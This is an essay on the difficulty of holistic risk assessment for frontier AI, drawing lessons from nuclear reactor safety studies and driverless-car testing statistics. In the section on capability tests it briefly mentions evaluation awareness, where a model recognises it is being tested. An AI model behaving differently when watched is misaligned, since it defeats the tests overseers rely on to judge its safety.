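# Why holistic risk assessment for AI is hard when the risks are serious and poorly understood

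## What a risk assessment needs to know

A risk assessment is a study of what can go wrong with a product or system, how likely each failure is, and how bad it would be. Engineers, doctors and insurers have long assessed power stations, aircraft, medicines and household goods this way. Governments now want risk assessments from the companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 law and the commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul all recommend such assessments but largely leave open how to do them.

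*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes five stages of risk management used in other industries. During planning, assessors define the system, its users and uses, and how much risk they would accept. During identification, they list hazards (potential sources of harm), the events these could lead to, and the consequences. During analysis, they estimate the likelihood and severity of the items on the list. During evaluation, they compare the result with the limit set during planning. Finally, if the risk is too high, the developers reduce it and the assessors repeat the process.

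The limit on acceptable risk can be an exact number. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to change it later to fit the result.

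Analysis often ends in a single number. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, gives the usual recipe: multiply the probability of an undesired event, normally per year, by its consequences, often in money. For a list of *n* separate harms, the products add up:

Risk = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + pₙ × sₙ

Here p₁ is the yearly chance of the first harm, s₁ is its severity, and so on for the other harms. If severity is measured in euros, the result is an average loss in euros per year.

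Multiplying each outcome's probability by its consequences and adding up the results loses information. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths comes out equal to the certainty of one death, though few people would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, therefore defined risk as a "set of triplets", which lists each scenario with its likelihood and its consequences kept separate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same three parts as questions in *Probabilistic risk analysis*: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would follow? In either form, the assessment can be no better than its list of scenarios.

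### Risk to whom

Two international documents define risk differently, and the difference matters for AI. ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), is a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are those of the organisation applying the standard. (ISO confirmed this edition in 2023 and has since marked it for revision.) ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), written for people who draft product standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Harm means injury to anyone's health, or damage to anyone's property or to the environment.

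If an AI company buys liability insurance, it has treated a risk under ISO 31000 because its finances are less exposed, but the risk is unchanged under Guide 51 because people outside the company are as likely to get hurt as before. Ziosi and colleagues take their sequence of stages from ISO 31000 but most of the content from Guide 51, and they leave out measures that only transfer a risk. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) likewise prefer the Guide 51 definition, because the risks of advanced AI extend beyond the developer to society at large.

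### Five requirements

The result of a risk assessment deserves trust only so far as five conditions hold.

1. Failures can be listed. Someone can write down the system's failure modes, the particular ways in which it can go wrong, without missing an important one.
2. Likelihoods have a basis. This may be a base rate, meaning how often the event has happened in a comparable past record, or a calculation from smaller events with known rates, as in the fault trees of reactor engineers.
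3. Tests resemble use. What happens in the trial is a fair guide to what will happen with real users.
4. The system stays the same long enough for results to hold.
5. Unlike harms can be weighed together, so that the assessors can reach a verdict on the system as a whole.

A medicine with a known risk to the liver comes close to meeting all five. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic harms, contrasts this example with AI. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and which laboratory tests reveal it, so it is on the list of possible harms before the first trial begins. The main unknown is how often the damage occurs at a given dose, which can be estimated from trials and patient records. Patients in the trial take the same drug as later patients, and the molecule does not change once it is on sale. The harm and the benefit also fall on the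 same person, so a doctor can weigh a small chance of liver failure against the disease.

Even drug testing meets these conditions imperfectly. A trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss an injury that affects one in 50,000. Carpenter and colleagues stress that medicine needed more than a century to build the vocabularies, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make it possible to count drug injuries.

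### What "holistic" adds

An assessment can meet all five conditions for one harm and still mislead readers about the system as a whole. A holistic risk assessment covers all the important kinds of harm, traces each one from the AI model through its use to the people affected, and gives an overall judgement.

Risk assessments tend to leave out what is hard to measure. *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), the National Academies' record of a June 2024 workshop, describes an example from New York City, which requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex, but not disability. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology recalled that when advocates asked why, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said more generally that evaluators usually measure what is easy to measure, which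 is often not what matters most.

Tests usually cover only part of the path from an AI model to harm. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a criminal group that extorts money from small firms by using AI to collect e-mail addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages. The damage depends partly on how well the model writes code, but also on how many such groups exist, how often they attack and how well the firms defend themselves. Yet Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind told the same workshop that most of the existing AI evaluations she had reviewed examined the model in isolation.

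The assessment must then combine the separate risks into an overall judgement, and AI has no settled method for doing this. The harms include financial loss, physical injury, violations of rights and diffuse damage such as the erosion of trust, and there is no common unit for comparing them. Assessors can take a weighted sum, but somebody has to choose the weights. They can also accept a risk in one place because of an equal or larger reduction elsewhere, but this is awkward if different people gain and lose. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers mostly decide about each risk separately and leave their judgement of the total risk implicit. They consider it still unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

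A risk assessment may need more than numbers. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022), the IBM researchers Piorkowski, Hind and Richards compare a good assessment to a medical examination, in which the doctor takes the patient's pulse and also asks how the patient feels. Each kind of answer can prompt further checks of the other kind.

### Events that nobody has listed

An insurer with decades of records on house fires faces ordinary risk, because it knows the possible events and roughly how likely they are. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a harder situation, Knightian uncertainty, in which we know the possible events but not their probabilities. Under radical uncertainty, a term Carpenter and colleagues take from John Kay and Mervyn King, there are possible events that nobody has thought of.

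Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. Their example of an imagined event comes from a US federal insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can start to calculate the losses once someone specifies the street corner, the quantity of caesium and the wind direction. Nobody can attach a probability to an event that nobody has described. Assessors who look only at the record make the mistake that the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, which is to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible. Carpenter and colleagues propose writing more scenarios like the Atlanta one and having underwriters put figures on them.

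For imagined events, risk scientists have ways to be honest about weak evidence. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends a range, such as a chance between 25% and 50%, in place of a bare 40%, together with a statement of how strong the underlying knowledge is. That helps with Knightian uncertainty. It does nothing for an event that is missing from the list, and a missing event can matter more than everything on it. Take an imaginary AI system with invented figures:

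| Event | Chance per year | Damage | Average damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with the system's help | 1 in 2 | $10 million | $5 million |
| Leak of customers' data | 1 in 10 | $30 million | $3 million |
| AI-assisted attack on a regional power grid | 1 in 1,000 | $20 billion | $20 million |

An assessor who considers only fraud and leaks reports a risk of $8 million a year, when the full figure is $28 million. Better research on fraud and leaks will not account for the missing $20 million. Even if both estimates were too high by half their value, correcting them would change the total by only $4 million.

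It is just as easy to make the opposite error and overestimate the risk. If the true chance of the grid attack is one in 100,000, it adds $200,000 a year to the total and hardly matters. The total therefore depends on a probability for which no record exists, and an optimist and a pessimist can each choose a value that gives the answer they expected.

Risk assessments of general-purpose AI are especially likely to miss hazards. Jackson and colleagues observe that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the failure modes, whereas a frontier model has a very wide range of abilities and people use it in open-ended settings. Some gaps are easier to fill than others. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points to "unknown knowns", hazards that another field has already documented but that AI testers overlook. Testers could find these by reading and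 asking around. For the remaining gaps, it helps to remember that "safe" in Guide 51 means protected from recognised hazards, not all hazards.

### What tests can establish

Much of the published testing of frontier models consists of capability evaluations, which examine what a model can do, such as finding a weakness in software or guiding a novice through a laboratory procedure. These evaluations provide neither of the two quantities in the risk formula. Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which is an explicit chain of causes from hazard to harm with a probability or size attached to each step. Two AI models with identical scores can carry very different risks if one runs behind strict access controls and anyone can download the other. Risk also depends on a system's propensity to attempt a harmful task, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)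 separates from its ability to complete one. Showing that a system has the ability is weak evidence that it has the propensity.

There is still a good argument for these evaluations. If a harm requires a skill that the model lacks, the model can't be used to cause it, and nobody needs to guess how many criminals would have tried. But it is hard to show that the skill is absent. Ziosi and colleagues note that a test may understate what a model can do if the testers allow it less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also worried about evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested.

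A finding can also become outdated as models improve. Carpenter and colleagues discuss an exercise, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. The result was evidence about those teams and the models of that time, but we can infer little from it about the far more capable models of late 2026.

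Test and evaluation is the broader practice of running planned trials of a system against stated requirements, before and after it enters service. Trials work well for proving that a failure exists. One public competition, which Ziosi and colleagues cite, collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models that seven companies had already put into use. Trials can also show that a new version does better than an old one under the same conditions, and can give a failure rate for those conditions.

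Tests are much weaker as proof that a failure is rare. Three hundred independent trials without a failure are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of about one in a hundred, which would mean a great many failures in a product with millions of users. Even this bound applies to real use only if the trials are a fair sample of it, and nobody can sample uses that customers have yet to invent. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the National Academies' workshop that the gap between behaviour in controlled safety assessments and behaviour after deployment was a key challenge. This gap creates uncertainty, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that it does not prove a system has a hidden dangerous ability.

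Testing after release can narrow the gap because it draws on real users. But by then the developer may have changed the model, its tools or its instructions, in which case earlier results come from a different version of the system.

### Who gains from an early release

The developer usually decides how long testing lasts and has reasons to keep it short. Release brings revenue, users and information about how people use the product, while a rival that releases first may keep the customers. Testing also costs money. At the workshop, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University called cost a significant barrier to evaluation and said that how much people learn from an assessment often depends on how much they invest in it.

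Much of the benefit of another month of testing, by contrast, goes to people outside the company who would otherwise suffer the harm, such as the small firm that loses its data. Carpenter and colleagues note that the public may also have to fund government compensation or endure the failure of critical infrastructure. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Lawsuits and a damaged reputation shift part of that cost back to the developer, but a company cannot pay for a catastrophe when the damage exceeds its assets. Delay also withholds whatever good the system would do, so the right amount of testing depends on how that loss compares with the harm that testing would prevent.

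The same interests can shape the assessment. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits described as "external". In many of these audits, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and may have been able to block publication of bad results. Such terms favour quick numerical tests over slower studies of how a system affects people.

### Three types of open problem

Only some of these difficulties require new science. Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in their survey into three types. In the first, scientific or technical consensus is lacking. For example, researchers do not agree on how to keep capability evaluations valid as models improve. In the second, AI practice conflicts with or strains established risk management, as when companies define acceptable risk by a level of capability and say little about likelihood or severity. In the third, experts agree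 on what organisations should do, but organisations do it badly or not at all. Most, for instance, do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Of the 39 problems in the survey, 8 are cases of missing consensus, 18 of conflict with established frameworks and 12 of poor implementation, while one has no label. The counts are a rough guide at best, because Ziosi and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and they warn that an area may have few entries because nobody understands it well enough to identify its problems. Still, 30 of the 39 concern how to fit or apply methods that other industries already have.

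## Nuclear reactors: estimating accidents that had not happened

In 1957 the US Congress was deciding who would pay for a reactor accident, and it wanted to know how bad one could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst case would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. The likelihood was harder to estimate. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and reported odds of around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

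Fifteen years later the commission decided to try to calculate it. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team of about 60 people who spent three years and $4 million on the work. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took it over and published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, which engineers usually call WASH-1400. It was the first large use of probabilistic risk assessment, which means estimating the chance of a rare accident by breaking it into smaller events whose chances can be estimated.

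The accident in question was a core melt. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it melts if cooling fails for long enough. Rasmussen's team concluded that only melting fuel could release a large amount of radioactivity. Commercial reactors of the type they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a melt. Adding military reactors brought the total to almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public. That suggested a rate below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, but the record was too short to distinguish 1 in 5,000 from 1 in a million.

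### From a broken pipe to a probability

An event tree traces what could happen after a first failure. Suppose a large cooling pipe breaks. The outcome then depends on whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether the equipment for removing radioactivity from the air works, and whether the containment (the sealed building around the reactor) holds. Each of the four can work or fail, which gives 16 possible sequences. The other systems can't run without electricity, so the analyst removes every branch where the power fails but another system works, which is about half the tree. The chance of each remaining sequence is the chance of the pipe break multiplied by the chance of each success or failure along the branch.

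A fault tree starts with one of those failures and works backward to its causes. Safety systems need alternating current to drive the pumps and direct current to run the controls, so losing either disables them. The analyst therefore adds the two probabilities. If each supply fails once in 1,000 demands, the systems lose power about twice in 1,000. The plant loses alternating current only if the outside grid and its own diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies those probabilities. The analyst keeps tracing causes until they reach failures that have a record, such as those of pumps, valves and relays, or of workers who leave a valve in the wrong position.

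Reactors had not run long enough to supply most of those records, so Rasmussen's team used failure rates from fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants. They usually gave each rate a range whose upper end was 10 or 100 times its lower end. They then used a computer to draw values at random from these ranges and see how much the final answer changed.

One of the team's own calculations concerns a plant that loses power from the grid. They expected this about once every five years. The backup system that supplies cooling water would then fail about 1.5 times in 10,000, and in one case out of five nobody would restore grid power within about an hour, which was roughly the time available. The yearly chance of a core melt by this route is therefore:

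0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006

That is six in a million. Nobody had seen this accident, but utilities had seen many power cuts and knew how long repairs took. The team could also calculate the backup system's failure rate from those of its parts.

### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. But suppose a tenth of each pump's failures have a shared cause that disables both, such as a flood in the pump room or a technician who makes the same mistake on each. Both pumps then fail together about once in 10,000 demands, roughly 100 times as often as multiplication suggests. A third pump in the same room would hardly help, because the flood would reach it too.

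The power-cut calculation already allows for one such link. The backup water system would fail 4 times in 100,000 with grid power available and 15 times in 100,000 without it, largely because some of the pumps then depend on the emergency diesel generators.

The team often had little evidence on how strongly two failures were linked. For an earthquake of the size the plants were built to survive, they gave each safety system a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage. Two systems would then fail together once in a million such earthquakes if the failures were independent, and once in 1,000 if one always accompanied the other. The team chose the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 3 in 100,000, and said it could be wrong by a factor of 30 either way. That range fairly reflects their uncertainty, but the choice of midpoint is little more than a convention.

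### The estimate and its critics

Adding up the important sequences gave a core-melt frequency of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. This was about 50 times the often-quoted figure of one in a million. The increase came mostly from less dramatic accidents. Designers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the team thought a small leak was ten times as likely, and emergency cooling was not much more reliable for small leaks than for large ruptures. Errors by operators and maintenance workers also contributed heavily.

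The executive summary gave a more reassuring impression. The team calculated that most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant, and that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. In a later history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded that the summary presented its low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty".

After complaints from Congressman Morris Udall, the commission appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying failures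 that share a cause. In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

The reviewers also doubted that the list of accidents was complete. Rasmussen's team had conceded that nobody could prove it was, but thought they were unlikely to have missed anything important. They had left out sabotage because they found no convincing way to estimate its probability. They had also judged cable fires a minor risk. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a large one while checking for air leaks with a candle. The team then estimated that fires like this might melt a core once in 100,000 reactor-years, a fifth of the total from all other causes. They left the total unchanged because the addition fell within its uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues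 remained unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added so little.

The nuclear industry objected to one part of the review. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* compares the review with earlier work by the utilities' research institute. It argues that, on its evidence, the 1975 figures could be too optimistic by at most a factor of four and were probably too pessimistic.

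On 18 January 1979 the commission sided with the reviewers. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare designs and rank accident sequences, but they could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

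### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. The reactor shut down as intended, and a relief valve opened to release pressure but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Other instruments misled them into thinking the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

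The accident combined an interruption to normal operation, a small leak and human error. Rasmussen's team had ranked all three high as contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained only six months earlier that the regulator neglected them in its research and inspection priorities. The containment held and little radioactivity escaped, which also fitted the Rasmussen study's claim that most core melts would do little harm to the public.

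Other parts of the study fared worse. Its event trees allowed for a complete core melt or none, and assumed that a melting core would eventually breach the containment. These assumptions proved too pessimistic at Three Mile Island, where the melting stopped partway and the steel vessel around the core survived. The study was also too optimistic about operators, because its fault trees dealt mainly with people failing to act, and much less with a crew misreading the situation and turning down equipment that is working. The reviewers had made a similar mistake when they counted the human ability to improvise, which helped at Browns Ferry, as a reason to think the risk estimates were too high.

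The accident was weaker evidence about the headline estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. American commercial reactors had by then run for very roughly 500 reactor-years, so the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2.5% at the estimated rate and about 14% at the upper bound. One accident can't establish which rate was right, but it favours the higher one.

### Learning from near misses

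The same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the problem in time, and the reactor was running at low power, so there was no damage. The crew at Three Mile Island never received a clear warning about the incident. After 1979 the utilities founded an institute to share such lessons, and the commission set up an office to analyse reports of faults from every plant.

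Analysts also began to study precursors, events that complete part of an accident sequence. For each one, they estimate the chance that it would have led to core damage. A fault that leaves a plant with a 1 in 100 chance of core damage is evidence about the risk even if no damage occurs. Regulators can therefore learn from hundreds of small events without waiting decades for a few large ones.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's next big study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), covered five plants. The commission reported that operating experience and further analysis had by then revealed failures that were less well recognised in 1975, such as leaking seals on the main coolant pumps and more ways for one system to disable another. The same experience and analysis had also revealed new ways for a crew to rescue a plant during an accident. *Severe Accident Risks* advised caution about any core-damage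 frequency below 1 in 100,000 per year, partly because the analysis might have left out some events. Peer review also improved when the commission convened a special committee of American and foreign experts in 1989 to examine the work.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complained that plant risk studies assumed that ageing did no damage, that reactor vessels could not fail and that workers made fewer mistakes than the operating record showed. Rasmussen's team had given vessel rupture a probability, one in 10 million per year, and calculated that rupture would matter only if it were about 100 times as likely. That is useful to know when the estimate is uncertain, but it doesn't answer the complaints about ageing or workers' mistakes.

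### The record after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three cores melted. The wave was more than twice as high as the plant was built to withstand. This was the same kind of failure as the pump-room flood, on a much larger scale. The 1975 study had considered tidal waves but dismissed them on the grounds that American design rules already dealt with them.

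The world's commercial reactors had by then run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Five of their cores had melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima, or one per 2,900 reactor-years. That rate is about seven times the 1975 estimate and slightly above its upper bound.

People who defend the estimates reply that Fukushima was one accident with one cause. Counting it once gives three accidents in 14,500 reactor-years, or about 1 in 4,800, which is four times the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000. If the estimate were right, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 4%. Defenders would also leave out Chernobyl because its Soviet design was very unlike the American plants in the study. In the United States alone, one core melt in roughly 3,500 reactor-years is unsurprising, since the 1975 rate gives about a one in six chance of at least one. Operators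 have since fixed many of the faults that caused the early accidents, so the historical average may overstate the present risk.

Critics answer that some counts leave out partial fuel melts at early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. They also point out that the industry can say after every accident that it has fixed the cause, as it could in both 1979 and 2011. The critics have the stronger argument about the worldwide record, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 1 in 20,000. But the estimate may not have been badly wrong for the two American plants that Rasmussen's team examined. With so few accidents, the observed rate depends heavily on which reactors and events one counts.

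### What a frontier model lacks

Even an estimate that is off by a factor of seven is respectable for an accident that had never happened, and that accuracy would be very hard to match for a frontier model. Rasmussen's team could start from data on pumps and valves that had failed thousands of times elsewhere. A frontier model consists of billions of numerical settings, none of which has its own failure rate. Jackson and colleagues add that the model's reasoning is opaque and that it can fail in ways that hide the error.

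A reactor also has a single purpose, and nearly all the serious harm it can do to the public involves melted fuel, so the team could concentrate on the accident sequences that end in melting. The harms AI can do, such as fraud, cyberattacks and bad medical advice, don't all pass through one event. Reactor designs also change slowly, yet the team still warned against extending their results beyond 100 reactors and about five years. AI changes faster, and five years ago the public had not yet seen ChatGPT. Reactors came reasonably close to meeting most of the five requirements for a trustworthy assessment, while frontier models have trouble with all of them.

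Supporters of AI risk modelling can reply that reactor risk assessment also began without good data. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission told Rasmussen's team to expect imprecise results and to treat the work as a first step. The work was useful long before anyone could trust its numbers. While tracing one accident sequence, the team noticed that two valves in a row separated the high-pressure reactor coolant from pipes too weak to hold it, and that nobody would know if the first valve failed. They estimated that this fault was the main contributor to the chance of a large release from the pressurised-water plant, and that testing the valves monthly would make the accident about 20 times less likely. Lewis and colleagues noted that the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now uses the team's method throughout its work, alongside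 engineering judgement.

I find this reply persuasive for the parts of an AI system that resemble a reactor's safety equipment.

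## Driverless cars: evidence that only driving could supply

A driverless car contains plenty of equipment of that kind, such as brakes, cameras and steering motors, and engineers can measure how often each part fails. But the software that distinguishes a plastic bag from a child has no such failure rate, so the developer has to let it drive and count what goes wrong. Measuring the rate of rare events like deaths this way takes an enormous amount of driving.

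### The rule of three

Suppose a car has fatal crashes at random, at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is e^(−rn). The highest rate that still fits a clean record, at the 95% confidence level, is the one at which so clean a record would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is why 300 trials without a failure still leave room for a failure rate of one in a hundred. American roads in the mid-2010s had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. To show that a driverless car is no worse, it would have to drive this far without a death:

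3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States.

Even a car twice as safe as the average driver would probably fail the test. It would still have 1.5 deaths on average over that distance, so its chance of having none is only 22%. After a single death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. If a car really is a fifth safer than human drivers, showing it takes roughly 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

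The formula also assumes that the software stays the same, that the test roads are a fair sample of the roads the car will use later, and that crashes are independent of one another. The first assumption fails when a developer improves its software every few weeks. Independence is doubtful too, because human drivers make their own mistakes, whereas a fleet of cars runs the same program and a faulty update can reach all of them overnight.

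One way to shorten the test is to count something more common than deaths. The safety engineer Peter Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, argued that seat belts and airbags will still stop crashes from becoming fatal when software is driving. The crash rate may therefore be the important number, and about a million miles would be enough to test it. The rule of three gives similar distances for the other human rates in RAND's report, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reproduces:

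| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Any crash, reported or not (estimate) | 382 | 0.8 million |

Paddock said at the time that even 10 million miles would support no statistical conclusions about safety, according to Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars*. Based on these figures, that is right for deaths but too pessimistic for crashes. However, crash rates can be used to estimate death rates only if the software's crashes are fatal about as often as human drivers' crashes. A car that avoids every minor crash could still have a rare fault at high speed that its low crash rate would not reveal.

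### Waymo's record

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities, has driven about as far as RAND's calculation requires. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than its benchmark for human drivers (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77). They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about three compared with the 58 expected at the benchmark rate.

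This does not mean Waymo has passed RAND's test, which requires a record with no deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it counts them together with serious injuries. Even if all three of those crashes were fatal, Waymo's death rate would be about the same as RAND's rate for human drivers. The large fall in serious crashes makes it likely that Waymo's cars also kill fewer people, but the published figures do not prove it. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found no fatal crashes of highly automated cars in federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. By then Waymo had driven only about 50 million miles without a driver, and having no fatal crashes over that distance is compatible with a rate of six deaths per 100 million miles, over five times the human rate.

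The comparison group is everyone who drives in the same counties, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo counts passenger-vehicle crashes in police records, excluding those on freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human crash figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach police records. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

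A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a harder standard. Waymo uses a model of an attentive driver in other research, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate is unknown. Insurance claims do allow a comparison with newer cars. A study with the insurer Swiss Re found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average car and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

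Waymo sells the rides, so it has an interest in the result, and it also chose the method. But federal rules require the company to report crashes, anyone can download the data, and academic journals have reviewed the method. The best check on Waymo's result is the study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

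IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that in 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would report, 68% below the human rate. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the researchers would have had to miss about 136 for the advantage to disappear. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars crashed 4% more often than people, though the sample was small. The study also relied on Waymo for the number of miles.

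Both analyses average over years of changing software. In Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer cautions that today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. Waymo replies that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown fast, and that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. This reply is reasonable if each version is a little better than the last, but it doesn't address a new fault in the latest one. Waymo relies on a separate review before each release to catch such faults.

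### Passengers as part of the test

Waymo could hardly have collected these miles before release. All the companies testing in California together logged a little over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California State Assembly. At that pace, 275 million miles would take thirty years. Waymo ran a public taxi service in Phoenix, and its driverless miles there rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's overall total had passed 220 million by March 2026, so it added roughly 50 million in the next three months.

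California does not require statistical proof of safety before driverless cars are deployed. A company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one before it may apply to deploy them (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a death is compatible with a death rate 5,500 times that of human drivers. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must find that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", which the regulations do not define, as the law blog Inside Global Tech notes. The decision therefore depends heavily on the regulator's judgement.

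This means passengers and pedestrians take part in the test. Waymo defends early deployment with another RAND study, which modelled the effect of releasing cars only slightly safer than people. In the model, releasing them early prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. But this argument assumes the cars are already slightly safer, which nobody could show beforehand. Expanding in stages is a compromise, because a bad surprise hurts fewer people when there are few cars on few roads. OpenAI makes a similar case for learning from the release of its chatbots.

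Each stage needs a boundary, which engineers call the operational design domain. It states the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as certain districts, types of road and kinds of weather. When Waymo enters a new city, it first drives with a specialist behind the wheel, then carries its own employees with nobody behind the wheel, and then admits the public. In July 2026, Waymo announced that Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa were about to enter the employee stage. The domain also limits what anyone can infer from the driving record. None of the cities in Waymo's analysis gets much snow, so the 271 million miles driven there provide no evidence about driving in snow.

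### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of freeway testing. In May 2026 it paused them because its cars had driven into construction zones, and it issued a recall. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* says that Waymo's June report to the federal government described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

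On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

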